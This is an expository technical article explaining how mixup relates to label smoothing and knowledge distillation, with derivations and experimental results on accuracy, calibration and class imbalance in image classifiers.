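# Mixup's soft targets, label smoothing and knowledge distillation: how they are related and what they explain about generalisation

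## Mixup, label smoothing and distillation defined

Mixup trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs or sound recordings into classes, on blends of two examples instead of single ones. It takes a weighted average of two inputs and averages their labels in the same proportion. For example, a pixel-by-pixel blend of 70% of a car photograph and 30% of a truck photograph is labelled 70% car and 30% truck. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *mixup* and found that image classifiers trained this way make fewer mistakes on photographs outside their training data. Mixup takes a few lines of code and almost no extra computing time, but researchers still disagree about why it works.

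One popular explanation of mixup's benefits focuses on its labels. Like mixup, label smoothing and knowledge distillation train on labels that spread over several classes, and both often improve results on new data. Label smoothing makes every label slightly less certain, while knowledge distillation trains one model to copy the probabilities that another model gives. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) groups mixup with distillation because both smooth the boundaries between classes, and Zhang and colleagues themselves noted mixup's similarity to label smoothing. If the methods work in similar ways, mixup's benefits might come from its labels, and the blended images would matter little. Whether that is right depends on how the methods' soft labels differ.

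### How a classifier learns from a target

For an input x, a neural network with K classes computes one number per class, the logit z_k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction, and that probability is its confidence.

Training compares these probabilities with a target. A hard target puts 1 on the correct class and 0 on all the others, while a soft target spreads the probability over several classes. The usual measure of the mismatch between a target q and an output p is the cross-entropy:

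H(q, p) = −Σ_k q_k log p_k

With a hard target, the cross-entropy reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss is 0.36 when that probability is 0.7 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. It never quite reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still lower its loss by pushing the correct logit further above the rest. With a soft target, the cross-entropy is smallest when p equals q exactly, so raising the correct logit past that point increases the loss. The gradient with respect to logit z_k is p_k − q_k, so each training step pushes a logit down where the output exceeds the target and up where it falls short.

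Standard training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, minimises the average loss over the n original examples and their hard targets:

(1/n) Σ_i H(y_i, p(x_i))

People care about the test error, the share of new examples that the model gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the error on the training examples. It can be very large because big networks can memorise. Zhang and colleagues replaced half the labels in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. A network with standard training fitted even the corrupted labels with less than 1% error, and by the end of training it got 44.6% of the test images wrong.

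A model can also do better on new data without getting more answers right, by being more honest about its doubts. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration by a simple standard: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the departure from that standard. It sorts n predictions into bins B_m by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

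ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

An ECE of 0.15 means that confidence and accuracy are 15 percentage points apart on average.

Accuracy and calibration don't always improve together. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 benchmark, its test error fell from 29% to 27% during a period when its cross-entropy on the test set got worse. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out that a classifier that always reports a confidence equal to its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling good predictions from bad ones. So even a correct argument that mixup improves calibration does not by itself explain why mixup lowers the error.

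### Mixup

Take two training examples, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), with hard targets y₁ and y₂. Mixup builds one virtual sample from them:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

The same mixing weight λ appears in both lines, and that shared λ is what ties the label to the picture. The two examples meet at random. In practice the program takes a batch of training images, shuffles a copy of it and blends the two batches. (Descriptions of mixup sometimes get this wrong. Valdenegro-Toro has the second example come from the neighbourhood of the first, which is a different method with different behaviour.)

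The mixing weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, which is symmetric about 1/2 and has a density proportional to λ^(α−1)(1−λ)^(α−1). At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. Below 1, the density concentrates near 0 and 1. At α = 0.2, about two draws in three give one image more than 90% of the weight, compared with one in five at α = 1. As α approaches 0, mixup reduces to standard training. A large α concentrates λ near 1/2. At α = 32, about 95% of draws fall between 0.38 and 0.62, and in the limit of large α the network trains only on equal averages of pairs.

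Zhang and colleagues presented mixup as a case of an older idea, vicinal risk minimisation. In standard training, the loss depends only on what the model does at the training points. In *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000), Chapelle, Weston and colleagues proposed spreading each training point into a cloud of nearby inputs, called its vicinity, and minimising the average loss over the clouds. If the clouds have zero width, this is the same as standard training. They showed that for linear regression with Gaussian clouds, the method is equivalent to ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to standard training.

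Mixup's vicinity is an odd one. In the clouds of Chapelle and colleagues, every point keeps the label of the example at the centre. Mixup replaces the cloud with line segments that run from each example to every other example in the training set, however far away, and the label changes steadily along each segment. The loss becomes a double sum:

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j E_λ [ H(λy_i + (1−λ)y_j, p(λx_i + (1−λ)x_j)) ]

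Here E_λ is the average over draws of λ. With 50,000 training images there are 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so training uses only a small fraction of them.

### Label smoothing and distillation

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), a paper mostly about network design. Their worry was the incentive described above, that hard targets reward ever larger gaps between logits. Their remedy mixes the hard target y with a fixed distribution over the classes, normally the uniform one:

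q_k = (1 − ε) y_k + ε/K

With three classes and ε = 0.1, the loss is smallest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 28, about 3.3, and any larger gap increases the loss. The smoothed loss equals (1 − ε) times the cross-entropy with the hard target plus ε times the cross-entropy with the uniform distribution, so label smoothing amounts to standard training with an added term that pulls predictions towards uniform. On ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, label smoothing lowered the error by about 0.2 percentage points.

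The effect on calibration can be much larger. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100 and measured an ECE of 0.150 with hard targets and 0.024 with ε = 0.05.

Distillation gets its soft targets from another model. In the version of Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a large network or a group of networks, the teacher, first learns the task. A smaller network, the student, then learns to match the teacher's probabilities. A good teacher is usually so confident that its probabilities are nearly a hard target, so both models divide their logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

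p_k(T) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities larger. The student minimises a weighted sum, (1 − β) H(y, p) + β H(p_teacher(T), p_student(T)), where y is the true hard target and β is the weight on the teacher's term. After training, the student uses T = 1.

The small probabilities matter because they show which mistakes the teacher is more likely to make. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a network is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot. In their tests on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one, trained alone, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. In another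 experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one parameter, the student's bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probability that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

### One photograph, four kinds of target

Suppose a classifier has three classes, car, garbage truck and carrot, and the training image is a car. For distillation, suppose the teacher gives these classes logits of 6, 2 and −2. At T = 1 its probabilities are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, and at T = 4 they soften to the values in the last row.

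| Method | What the network sees | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target | the car | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | the car | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Mixup, λ = 0.7, truck as partner | 70% car, 30% truck | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Mixup, λ = 0.7, carrot as partner | 70% car, 30% carrot | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Distillation, T = 4 | the car | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The mixup row with the truck and the distillation row look alike, but only the teacher's 0.24 depends on what the car in this photograph looks like. A boxy delivery van would get more than 0.24 on garbage truck and a sports car less. Mixup assigns 0.3 because the randomly chosen partner happened to be a truck, however truck-like the car is. If the classes are equally common, the next partner is as likely to be a carrot. Random pairing supplies no information about which classes resemble each other.

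Label smoothing supplies none either, and its target is the same for every car. It also changes the target independently of the input, whereas mixup changes the two together, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2017. When mixup puts 0.3 on garbage truck, the picture contains a faint truck, and a network can in principle work out the proportion from the pixels. Nothing in the picture corresponds to the 0.033 that label smoothing puts on carrot. Basic distillation, like label smoothing, leaves the input unchanged.

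These differences affect how well a network works as a teacher. Müller and colleagues trained a digit classifier with label smoothing, and its test error was 0.59%, against 0.67% for one trained with hard targets and dropout (a method that randomly switches off units during training). But the student distilled from the label-smoothed teacher did worse than the other teacher's student, with 0.91% error against 0.74%. They argue that label smoothing pulls all the examples of a class into a tight cluster, equally far from every other class. This erases information about how much each example resembles the other classes, which a student would otherwise learn from.

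### How much mixup helps, and who uses it

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, mixup with α = 1 cut the test error of the 18-layer PreAct ResNet-18 from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, mixup with α = 0.2 cut the error of the 50-layer ResNet-50 from 23.6% to 22.1%. The networks are old now, but the gains were large for such a small change to the training code. The CIFAR-10 result slightly overstates mixup's benefit, since heavier weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) lowered the baseline error to about 5.2% in the same paper's ablation runs.

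The gain also depended on training time, network size and α. The ImageNet result took 200 passes through the data; after 90 passes the improvement was only 0.2 points. On a speech-command task, mixup helped the larger of two networks and hurt the smaller, whose test error rose from 10.3% to 11.3% at α = 0.2. As α grew, the error on the real training images rose and the generalisation gap shrank, and the best balance between the two depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, values between 0.1 and 0.4 helped, while large ones left the network unable to fit the data. The inventors wrote that they had no good theory of where the best balance should be.

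Mixup is routine today in image classification. Three 2026 papers on image models, *Masked Swingers* (2026), *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) and *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), use nearly the same ImageNet recipe, which combines mixup with α = 0.8, the related method CutMix (which pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels by area) and label smoothing of 0.1. Using mixup and label smoothing together suggests that they are not the same thing, although training recipes often include methods out of habit. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), which describes a family of object detectors, leaves mixup off for the smallest model and raises it to 0.20 for the largest, which fits the 2017 finding that bigger networks benefit more. Medical imaging uses mixup too, and the shared training recipe in *Is a CNN-Transformer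 Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model* (2026) includes it with α = 0.4. For text, by contrast, mixup is largely confined to classification, and researchers have explored it less for models that generate text, according to *The Art of Mixology* (2026).

Van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained Perch 2.0, Google DeepMind's model for recognising animal sounds, on blends of up to five recordings. They gave every species in a blend equal weight instead of using mixup's proportional labels, because they wanted the model to recognise a quiet bird as confidently as a loud one. In a second phase of training, the model learned from soft targets produced by another part of the same network, and an automatic search over settings selected little or no mixing. The teacher's targets might have made mixup redundant, but the search also selected a smaller learning rate and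 less dropout, so the result doesn't show whether they did.

### What a resemblance has to predict

Any two methods that train on soft targets are similar in some way, so noting a similarity doesn't explain anything by itself. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that an idea about machine learning is useful when it predicts a specific pattern that an experiment could fail to find, and that "better generalization" is too vague to count. Mixup is one of his examples. If it works by making networks behave linearly between training examples, then the logits should change at a roughly steady rate as one image fades into another, which an experiment can check.

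The label-based explanations also need to be tested by changing one part of mixup at a time, since each implies that some changes will keep the gain and others will lose it. If the benefit comes from soft labels alone, label smoothing on unblended photographs should give most of it, and blended photographs with hard targets should give little. If it comes from the tie between picture and label, a network trained on blended pictures and softened labels that don't share the same λ should do worse than one trained with real mixup. A benefit like distillation's would have to come from information about which classes are similar. Randomly chosen partners don't supply that information, so anyone who claims such a benefit has to explain where else it comes from. If the benefit comes from interpolating between close neighbours, choosing partners only from nearby examples should work at least as well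 as choosing them at random.

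## The label smoothing contained in mixup

*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) proves that averaging the targets of all the virtual samples in which one training example has the larger share gives a label-smoothed version of that example's own target. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) had already described α as controlling the smoothing of the labels along with the blending of the images. The theorem gives the amount of smoothing, and it holds exactly for any training set and any model.

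### From pairs to single examples

Mixup's loss is a sum over pairs and label smoothing's is a sum over single examples, so the proof has to turn one kind of sum into the other. Write m_ij(λ) for the loss on the virtual sample that gives weight λ to example i and the rest to example j:

m_ij(λ) = H(λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j, p(λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j))

A blend of 30% car and 70% truck is the same virtual sample as a blend of 70% truck and 30% car. In symbols, m_ij(1 − λ) = m_ji(λ). Mixup's double sum includes both orders of every pair, and the Beta(α, α) distribution is symmetric about 1/2. Swapping the two examples whenever λ falls below 1/2 therefore leaves the total loss unchanged. After the swap, the first example always has the larger share, θ = max(λ, 1 − λ), which follows the same Beta distribution restricted to [1/2, 1].

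Now group the virtual samples by the example with the larger share. The loss becomes

(1/n) Σ_i E_{θ,j} [ H(θy_i + (1 − θ)y_j, p(θx_i + (1 − θ)x_j)) ]

where E_{θ,j} averages over θ and over a partner j from the whole training set. This looks like standard training, except that each example appears in a different random version every time.

To find the average version, note that the average partner is just the mean of the training set: the mean input x̄ and the mean target ȳ, which lists the class frequencies. Since θ and the partner are independent, the average input and target for example i are

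x_i′ = x̄ + E[θ](x_i − x̄)

y_i′ = ȳ + E[θ](y_i − ȳ)

Both have moved towards the mean of the data by the same factor, E[θ]. For photographs, the average input is a paler version of the original on top of the faint grey blur produced by averaging thousands of photographs.

Whatever the averages leave out is noise. The input noise is

δ_i = (θ − E[θ])x_i + (1 − θ)x_j − (1 − E[θ])x̄

and the target noise η_i has the same form, with y in place of x. Both have mean zero. Putting the parts together gives the theorem:

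mixup loss = (1/n) Σ_i E_{θ,j} [ H(y_i′ + η_i, p(x_i′ + δ_i)) ]

Mixup is therefore standard training on a shrunken dataset, with noise that moves each input and its target together. (The noise also acts as a set of penalties on the network, which is a separate effect from the smoothing.)

The average mixup target y_i′ can also be written as

y_i′ = (1 − ε)y_i + εȳ, with ε = 1 − E[θ]

This is the label smoothing formula of Szegedy and colleagues, with the class frequencies as the fixed distribution. Since 1 − θ is the smaller of the two shares, ε is the average share of the fainter image.

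### How much smoothing each α gives

At α = 1, θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/2 and 1, so E[θ] = 0.75 and ε = 0.25. With ten balanced classes, each class has frequency 0.1, so the average target puts 0.75 + 0.025 = 0.775 on the true class and 0.025 on each of the other nine.

| α | E[θ] | ε | Average target on the true class, ten balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.947 |
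| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.909 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.856 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.795 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| 32 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.595 |

As α approaches 0, so does ε, and as α grows without limit, ε approaches 1/2, the most smoothing this average can contain.

These values overlap with those used in ordinary label smoothing. Szegedy and colleagues used ε = 0.1 on ImageNet. Mixup gives the same ε at α = 0.2, which Zhang and colleagues used on that benchmark. Valdenegro-Toro gives the usual range for α as 0.1 to 0.4, which corresponds to an ε of 0.06 to 0.16. But Zhang and colleagues used α = 1 on CIFAR, which gives an ε of 0.25, five times the 0.05 that Müller and colleagues used for label smoothing on CIFAR-100. Recent ImageNet recipes combine mixup with label smoothing. Leaving CutMix aside, mixup at α = 0.8 and label smoothing of 0.1 together give an average target with an ε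 of about 0.31.

Papers define ε differently, so comparing published values requires checking the convention. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) sets the smoothed target to 1 − ε for the true class and ε/(K − 1) for each of the others, so the target of 0.775 in the example above corresponds to ε = 0.225. The difference between conventions is small with many classes, but with two classes a single target can correspond to an ε of 0.25 under one convention and 0.125 under the other.

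The ImageNet results are only weak evidence that mixup is more than label smoothing. At about the same ε, mixup lowered the error by far more than label smoothing did, but the two results come from different networks and training schedules, and with shorter training mixup's gain was no larger than label smoothing's.

### Smoothing and the entropy of predictions

Smoother targets should make a model less certain, and Carratino and colleagues proved a version of this in their Proposition 1. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, S(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes are equally likely.

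The proposition compares two models that use the same inputs and the cross-entropy loss. Their logits are linear functions of the input, z = Wx. One model fits the hard targets y_i and gives predictions p_i on the training examples. The other fits the smoothed targets y_i′ and gives predictions r_i. Then

average of S(r_i) ≥ E[θ] · (average of S(p_i)) + (1 − E[θ]) · S(ȳ)

With ten balanced classes, S(ȳ) is log 10, or about 2.30. At α = 1, the second term alone is 0.58, so the smoothed model has at least that much average entropy even if the hard-target model is almost certain about every input. Smoothing raises the average entropy or leaves it unchanged whenever the hard-target model's average entropy is at most S(ȳ). This condition always holds with balanced classes, because no distribution over K classes has an entropy above log K.

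The proof relies on the fact that a linear model's errors, weighted by the inputs, sum to zero at the optimum. For the hard-target model, this means Σ_i (p_i − y_i)x_iᵀ = 0. The smoothed model satisfies the same condition with r_i and y_i′ in place of p_i and y_i, and the r_i have the highest average entropy of all the sets of predictions that satisfy it. Shrinking the hard-target model's predictions towards the class frequencies gives q_i = E[θ]p_i + (1 − E[θ])ȳ. These also satisfy the smoothed condition, so their average entropy can't exceed that of the r_i. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of each q_i is at least the weighted average of the entropies of p_i and ȳ. Combining these two inequalities gives the bound.

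This does not automatically carry over to a deep network, where the errors at the end of training need not cancel in this way. The proposition also leaves the inputs unshrunk and covers only predictions on the training examples. For deep networks, the support is experimental. Carratino and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and compared its confidence on the test images. Its predictions were very confident after standard training, less confident after label smoothing, and least confident after mixup.

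Higher entropy also doesn't imply fewer mistakes. The proposition applies to linear models, where mixup may not affect accuracy. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* (Chidambaram et al., 2022) proves that mixup learns the same classifier as standard training for a large class of linear models and linearly separable datasets.

### A correction at test time

If mixup trains the network on shrunken inputs, then ordinary test photographs are slightly the wrong kind of input. Carratino and colleagues therefore propose to shrink each test input in the same way and to stretch the output back:

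prediction(x) = ȳ(1 − 1/E[θ]) + (1/E[θ]) · f(E[θ]x + (1 − E[θ])x̄)

At α = 1, this means blending the test photograph with 25% of the mean training photograph and then multiplying the network's output by 4/3. The output f is the vector of logits before the softmax, as the notation in the 2022 journal version makes clear.

When the classes are balanced, the term with ȳ adds the same constant to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output. The output correction then only divides the logits by E[θ]. This is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend for repairing calibration after training, with E[θ] as the temperature (T in distillation). People usually choose the temperature on held-out data, but the correction sets it from α alone. When α = 1, the temperature is 0.75, and since that is below 1, it makes predictions more confident. Temperature scaling never changes which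 class is ranked first, so on balanced data any gain in accuracy has to come from shrinking the input.

The correction does not fully undo the smoothing, because the smoothing in the theorem acts on probabilities and the correction rescales logits. Suppose a network outputs exactly the average target for α = 1 and ten classes, which is 0.775 on the true class and 0.025 on each of the others. Reversing the smoothing would give 1 and 0. The correction multiplies the logits by 4/3, which gives about 0.915 on the true class, the same as the target of ordinary label smoothing with ε of about 0.09.

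Some networks make this correction automatically. If the data have mean zero and the logits grow in proportion to the input, as in a network of linear layers and ReLU units without bias terms, then multiplying the input by E[θ] multiplies the logits by E[θ], and the division restores them. Such a network would assign a probability of 0.775 to the correct class for a shrunken photograph of a car and 0.915 for the original. So even in this idealised case, which ignores the noise, predictions on real photographs are smoothed much less than the ε of 0.25 suggests. Carratino and colleagues also note that a variant of mixup analysed by Linjun Zhang and colleagues in 2021 needs no correction, because its mixed input, x_i + (1/λ − 1)x_j, keeps the main example at full strength.

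On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correction raised the accuracy of mixup-trained 34-layer ResNets and lowered their test loss and ECE. Larger values of α brought larger improvements, as the theory predicts, because they involve more shrinking. The same correction always made networks with standard training worse, which suggests that it repairs something specific to mixup.

The gains in accuracy on ImageNet were tiny. With a ResNet-50 at α = 0.5, accuracy rose from 77.66% to 77.80%, while ECE fell from 0.071 to 0.028. At α = 0.25, accuracy rose from 77.54% to 77.64%, a gain smaller than the standard error of about 0.2 points, and ECE got slightly worse, from 0.024 to 0.029.

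The correction made results worse on corrupted images. Carratino and colleagues tested the CIFAR networks on test images corrupted in 19 ways, such as by added noise, at five intensities. Uncorrected mixup did better on nearly every measure, and its lead grew with the intensity. On the corrupted version of ImageNet, at α = 0.5, the correction lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 47.2% and raised ECE from 0.079 to 0.110. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs for the same classes, the correction raised accuracy by about 0.2 points at both values of α, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.072 at α = 0.5 and more than doubled at α = 0.25. A likely reason is that a fixed temperature below 1 adds confidence to every prediction, including those on unfamiliar images where the network was already too confident.

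Other experiments also cast doubt on the idea that α determines the right temperature. In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues fitted a temperature to an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with mixup at α = 1, and its ECE fell from 0.121 to 0.009. But in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023), fitted temperatures made very little difference to mixup-trained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number benchmark SVHN. The latter paper notes that earlier studies used extra regularisation such as weight decay and data augmentation. So the best temperature seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe, which the formula leaves out. Wang and colleagues also found that mixup is often worse calibrated than standard training after both have been given a fitted temperature, and *Tailoring Mixup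 to Data for Calibration* (2023) reports the same problem.

### Same-class pairs and unequal classes

If both examples in a pair belong to the same class, such as two cars, the target stays hard at every mixing weight. With ten balanced classes, this happens in one pair in ten. In the other nine, the true class has an average share of 0.75, so its average over all pairs is 0.775. With two balanced classes, half of all pairs keep a hard target.

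The amount of smoothing therefore depends on the choice of partners as well as on α. For any rule that picks partners independently of θ, the average target is E[θ] times the example's own target plus 1 − E[θ] times the average target of its partners. If partners always come from the same class, the smoothing disappears, but the inputs still shrink, towards the mean of their class. Pairing each example with close neighbours, which usually share its class, has a similar but weaker effect. Valdenegro-Toro describes mixup's label smoothing as instance-dependent, assuming that the partners are neighbours, but with random pairing all examples of a class have the same average target.

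Unequal class sizes make a bigger difference, because the fixed distribution is then no longer uniform. Suppose 90% of the training photographs show cars, 10% show garbage trucks, and α = 1. A car's average target is 0.975 on car, while a truck's is 0.775 on truck and 0.225 on car. Uniform label smoothing with the same ε of 0.25 would give both classes 0.875. Mixup therefore barely smooths the common class but shifts the rare class's targets heavily toward it.

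Across the whole dataset, mixup keeps the average share of cars at 90%, while uniform smoothing would lower it to 80%. Xu, Chai and Yuan (2021), in *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective*, prove a related result for long-tailed data, where a few classes have most of the examples and many have very few. If each virtual sample counts towards the class with the larger share, the virtual samples have the same class distribution as the original data. On a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100, they found that mixup barely improved accuracy and left the network overconfident. They propose UniMix, which picks partners from rare classes more often and gives those classes more weight in the blend.

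*Label-Occurrence-Balanced Mixup for Long-tailed Recognition* (2021) calls the tendency of common classes' labels to dominate the others in mixed data "label suppression". According to *Mix from Failure* (2024), mixup can amplify a network's bias when there are many classes and the imbalance is severe. The uneven smoothing may be part of the cause, since it takes the most probability away from the classes with the fewest examples. Mixup contains ordinary, uniform label smoothing only when the classes are balanced.

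### An average over different pictures

The most serious limit on the identity is that the average mixup target is taken over pictures that look different. When a car is blended with a truck, the target for car is 0.9 if the picture is 90% car and 0.6 if it is 60% car. A network that can tell these pictures apart does best by matching each target separately. Label smoothing makes the network unsure about unblended photographs, but the mixup loss doesn't have to, because the target becomes hard as the car's share approaches 100%.

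The value of ε also depends on how the virtual samples are grouped. If the proof skipped the swap and assigned every virtual sample to the first example in the pair, even when the second had the larger share, the first example's average weight would be 1/2. The same algebra would then give an equally exact identity with ε = 1/2 at every α, even an α so close to 0 that mixup is practically standard training. The swap gives a far more sensible ε because it assigns each blend to the image that dominates it. But the loss is the same under both groupings, so ε can't by itself measure how much smoothing a network undergoes.

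Mixup also shrinks the inputs, which can offset the effect of smoothing the targets. In linear regression with squared error, smoothing the targets alone would multiply every fitted slope by E[θ], or 0.75 at α = 1. Shrinking the inputs by the same factor multiplies the slopes by 1/E[θ] and restores them exactly. Carratino and colleagues prove that full mixup, noise included, gives the same fitted line as ordinary least squares. So although mixup contains a good deal of label smoothing by the formula, the smoothing has no effect in this case. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) derives both methods from one general framework but keeps them distinct. Label smoothing changes the labels of the original examples, while mixup replaces the examples with its virtual samples.

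Wang and colleagues tested the theorem's split on image classifiers by training networks on the shrunken inputs and smoothed targets, x_i′ and y_i′, without the noise. Averaged over four ResNets, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.0 percentage points lower than with standard training, whereas full mixup at α = 1 raised it by 1.5 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 3.9 points lower without the noise and 3.6 points higher with full mixup. Part of the drop may come from a mismatch between training and testing, since Wang and colleagues do not mention shrinking the test images. Even so, label smoothing and shrunken inputs did not reproduce mixup's gain in accuracy without the noise.

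## How linked changes in inputs and targets regularise a model

Shrinkage and smoothing alone don't reproduce mixup's gain in accuracy, so most of the gain seems to depend on the noise. This noise is unusual because it changes inputs and targets together. When a blend contains more truck than average, its target also gives truck more weight than average. Carratino and colleagues work out how this link affects a model.

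The noise has two sources: the mixing weight varies, and so does the partner. Both affect the input noise δ_i and the target noise η_i in the same way, so the averages of their products have matching forms:

average of δ_i δ_iᵀ = σ²(x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ + γ² Σ_xx

average of η_i δ_iᵀ = σ²(y_i − ȳ)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ + γ² Σ_yx

Here σ² is the variance of the larger share θ, and γ² is the average of (1 − θ)². Σ_xx is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Σ_yx contains the covariances between targets and inputs. At α = 1, σ² is 1/48 and γ² is 1/12. If the two kinds of noise were independent, the second average would be zero.

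### Fitting a straight line

The link is easiest to see in a regression with one input x and one numerical target y, both with mean zero. The least-squares slope is the average of xy divided by the average of x². Suppose these averages are 2 and 1, so the slope is 2.

Shrinking the targets cancels the effect of shrinking the inputs, so only the noise can change the slope. At α = 1, the noise adds σ² + γ², or 5/48, to the average of x² for the shrunken inputs. If the input noise were independent of the target noise, the average of xy would not change and the slope would fall to 27/16, about 1.69. Because mixup links the two, the average of xy rises by the same proportion as the average of x², and the slope remains 2.

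| What changes, at α = 1 | Average of x² | Average of xy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Targets shrink | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Inputs and targets shrink | 0.563 | 1.125 | 2 |
| Both shrink, with unlinked noise | 0.667 | 1.125 | 1.69 |
| Inputs blend, target of the larger share stays | 0.667 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Mixup | 0.667 | 1.333 | 2 |

There is a simple reason why mixup returns the original slope. If a line misses two examples by e_i and e_j, it misses their blend by λe_i + (1 − λ)e_j. Squaring this and averaging over all pairs gives the ordinary mean squared error times the average of λ² + (1 − λ)², as long as the errors average to zero, which the intercept ensures. At α = 1 that factor is 2/3. Mixup therefore multiplies the loss by a constant, and the same line minimises it. The argument works for any number of inputs and for data that don't lie on a line. (Carratino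 and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a longer route and print a different factor, apparently because of a slip in the algebra.)

So all the parts of mixup cancel in linear least squares, but in a classifier with a softmax and several layers they don't, and the remainder regularises the model.

### What the noise penalises in a classifier

Carratino and colleagues approximate the loss around each shrunken example with a second-order Taylor expansion in the noise. The first-order terms average to zero because the noise has mean zero. The remaining terms depend on the noise only through the averages of products above.

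Take two classes, car and truck, and a single input x. The network computes one logit f(x), which gives a probability p of car. Let f′ and f″ be the slope and curvature of the logit at the shrunken input, and let v = p(1 − p), which is largest when the network is unsure. Write s² for the average of δ_i² and c for the average of δ_iη_i. The average loss on blends dominated by example i is then approximately

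H(y_i′, p) + ½ v s² f′² − c f′ + ½ (p − y_i′) s² f″

The term with f′² penalises steep slopes in either direction. The term −c f′ exists only because the noise is linked, and it rewards a slope in the direction in which the target changes. Completing the square combines them:

½ v s² (f′ − c/(v s²))² − c²/(2 v s²)

The noise therefore pulls the slope of the logit, f′, towards c/(v s²). The slope of the probability is v f′, so the noise pulls it towards c/s². Carratino and colleagues show that c/s² is the slope of an ordinary linear fit to the training data in which example i has extra weight. By their formula, the extra weight at α = 1 is a quarter of the whole dataset's weight. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, this is equivalent to adding 12,500 copies of example i.

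Suppose the training set is one truck at x = −1, with target 0, and one car at x = 1, with target 1. At α = 1, the shrunken car lies at x = 0.75 with a smoothed target of 0.875, and c/s² is 0.5. The straight line from the truck to the car passes through that point and has a slope of 0.5. The smoothed target therefore gives the network the line's height at that point, and the linked noise gives it the slope.

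With many inputs and classes, f′ becomes the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every logit with respect to every pixel. The penalty pulls the Jacobian towards that of a multi-class linear fit. If the input and target noise were independent, c would be zero and the penalty would pull the Jacobian towards zero instead, as dropout does. Carratino and colleagues consider the linear fit a more informative goal than zero slopes. They suggest this may be why mixup's inventors got worse results when they mixed inputs and targets independently. But a linear function of raw pixels is a crude guide to what a photograph shows, so it isn't obvious that imitating one should help much.

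The full expansion for the cross-entropy contains two more penalties. The curvature penalty, ½(p − y_i′)s²f″, appears because a curved function's average over noisy inputs differs from its value at their mean. If the network gives too little probability to car, the loss falls when the logit curves upwards, since this raises the average logit. The last penalty, −c²/(2vs²), contains no slope. Taken alone, it favours confident predictions, but it comes from completing the square and can be interpreted only together with the Jacobian penalty. The noise in the targets has no separate effect, because the cross-entropy is linear in the target.

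### Why soft targets matter for easy examples

Label smoothing also helps to maintain the penalty on steep slopes, because it discourages the extremely confident predictions that make v small. If a network gives a 99.9% probability that a photograph shows a car, v is about 0.001 and the penalty nearly disappears. Dropout's penalty also weakens on examples that a network classifies with high confidence.

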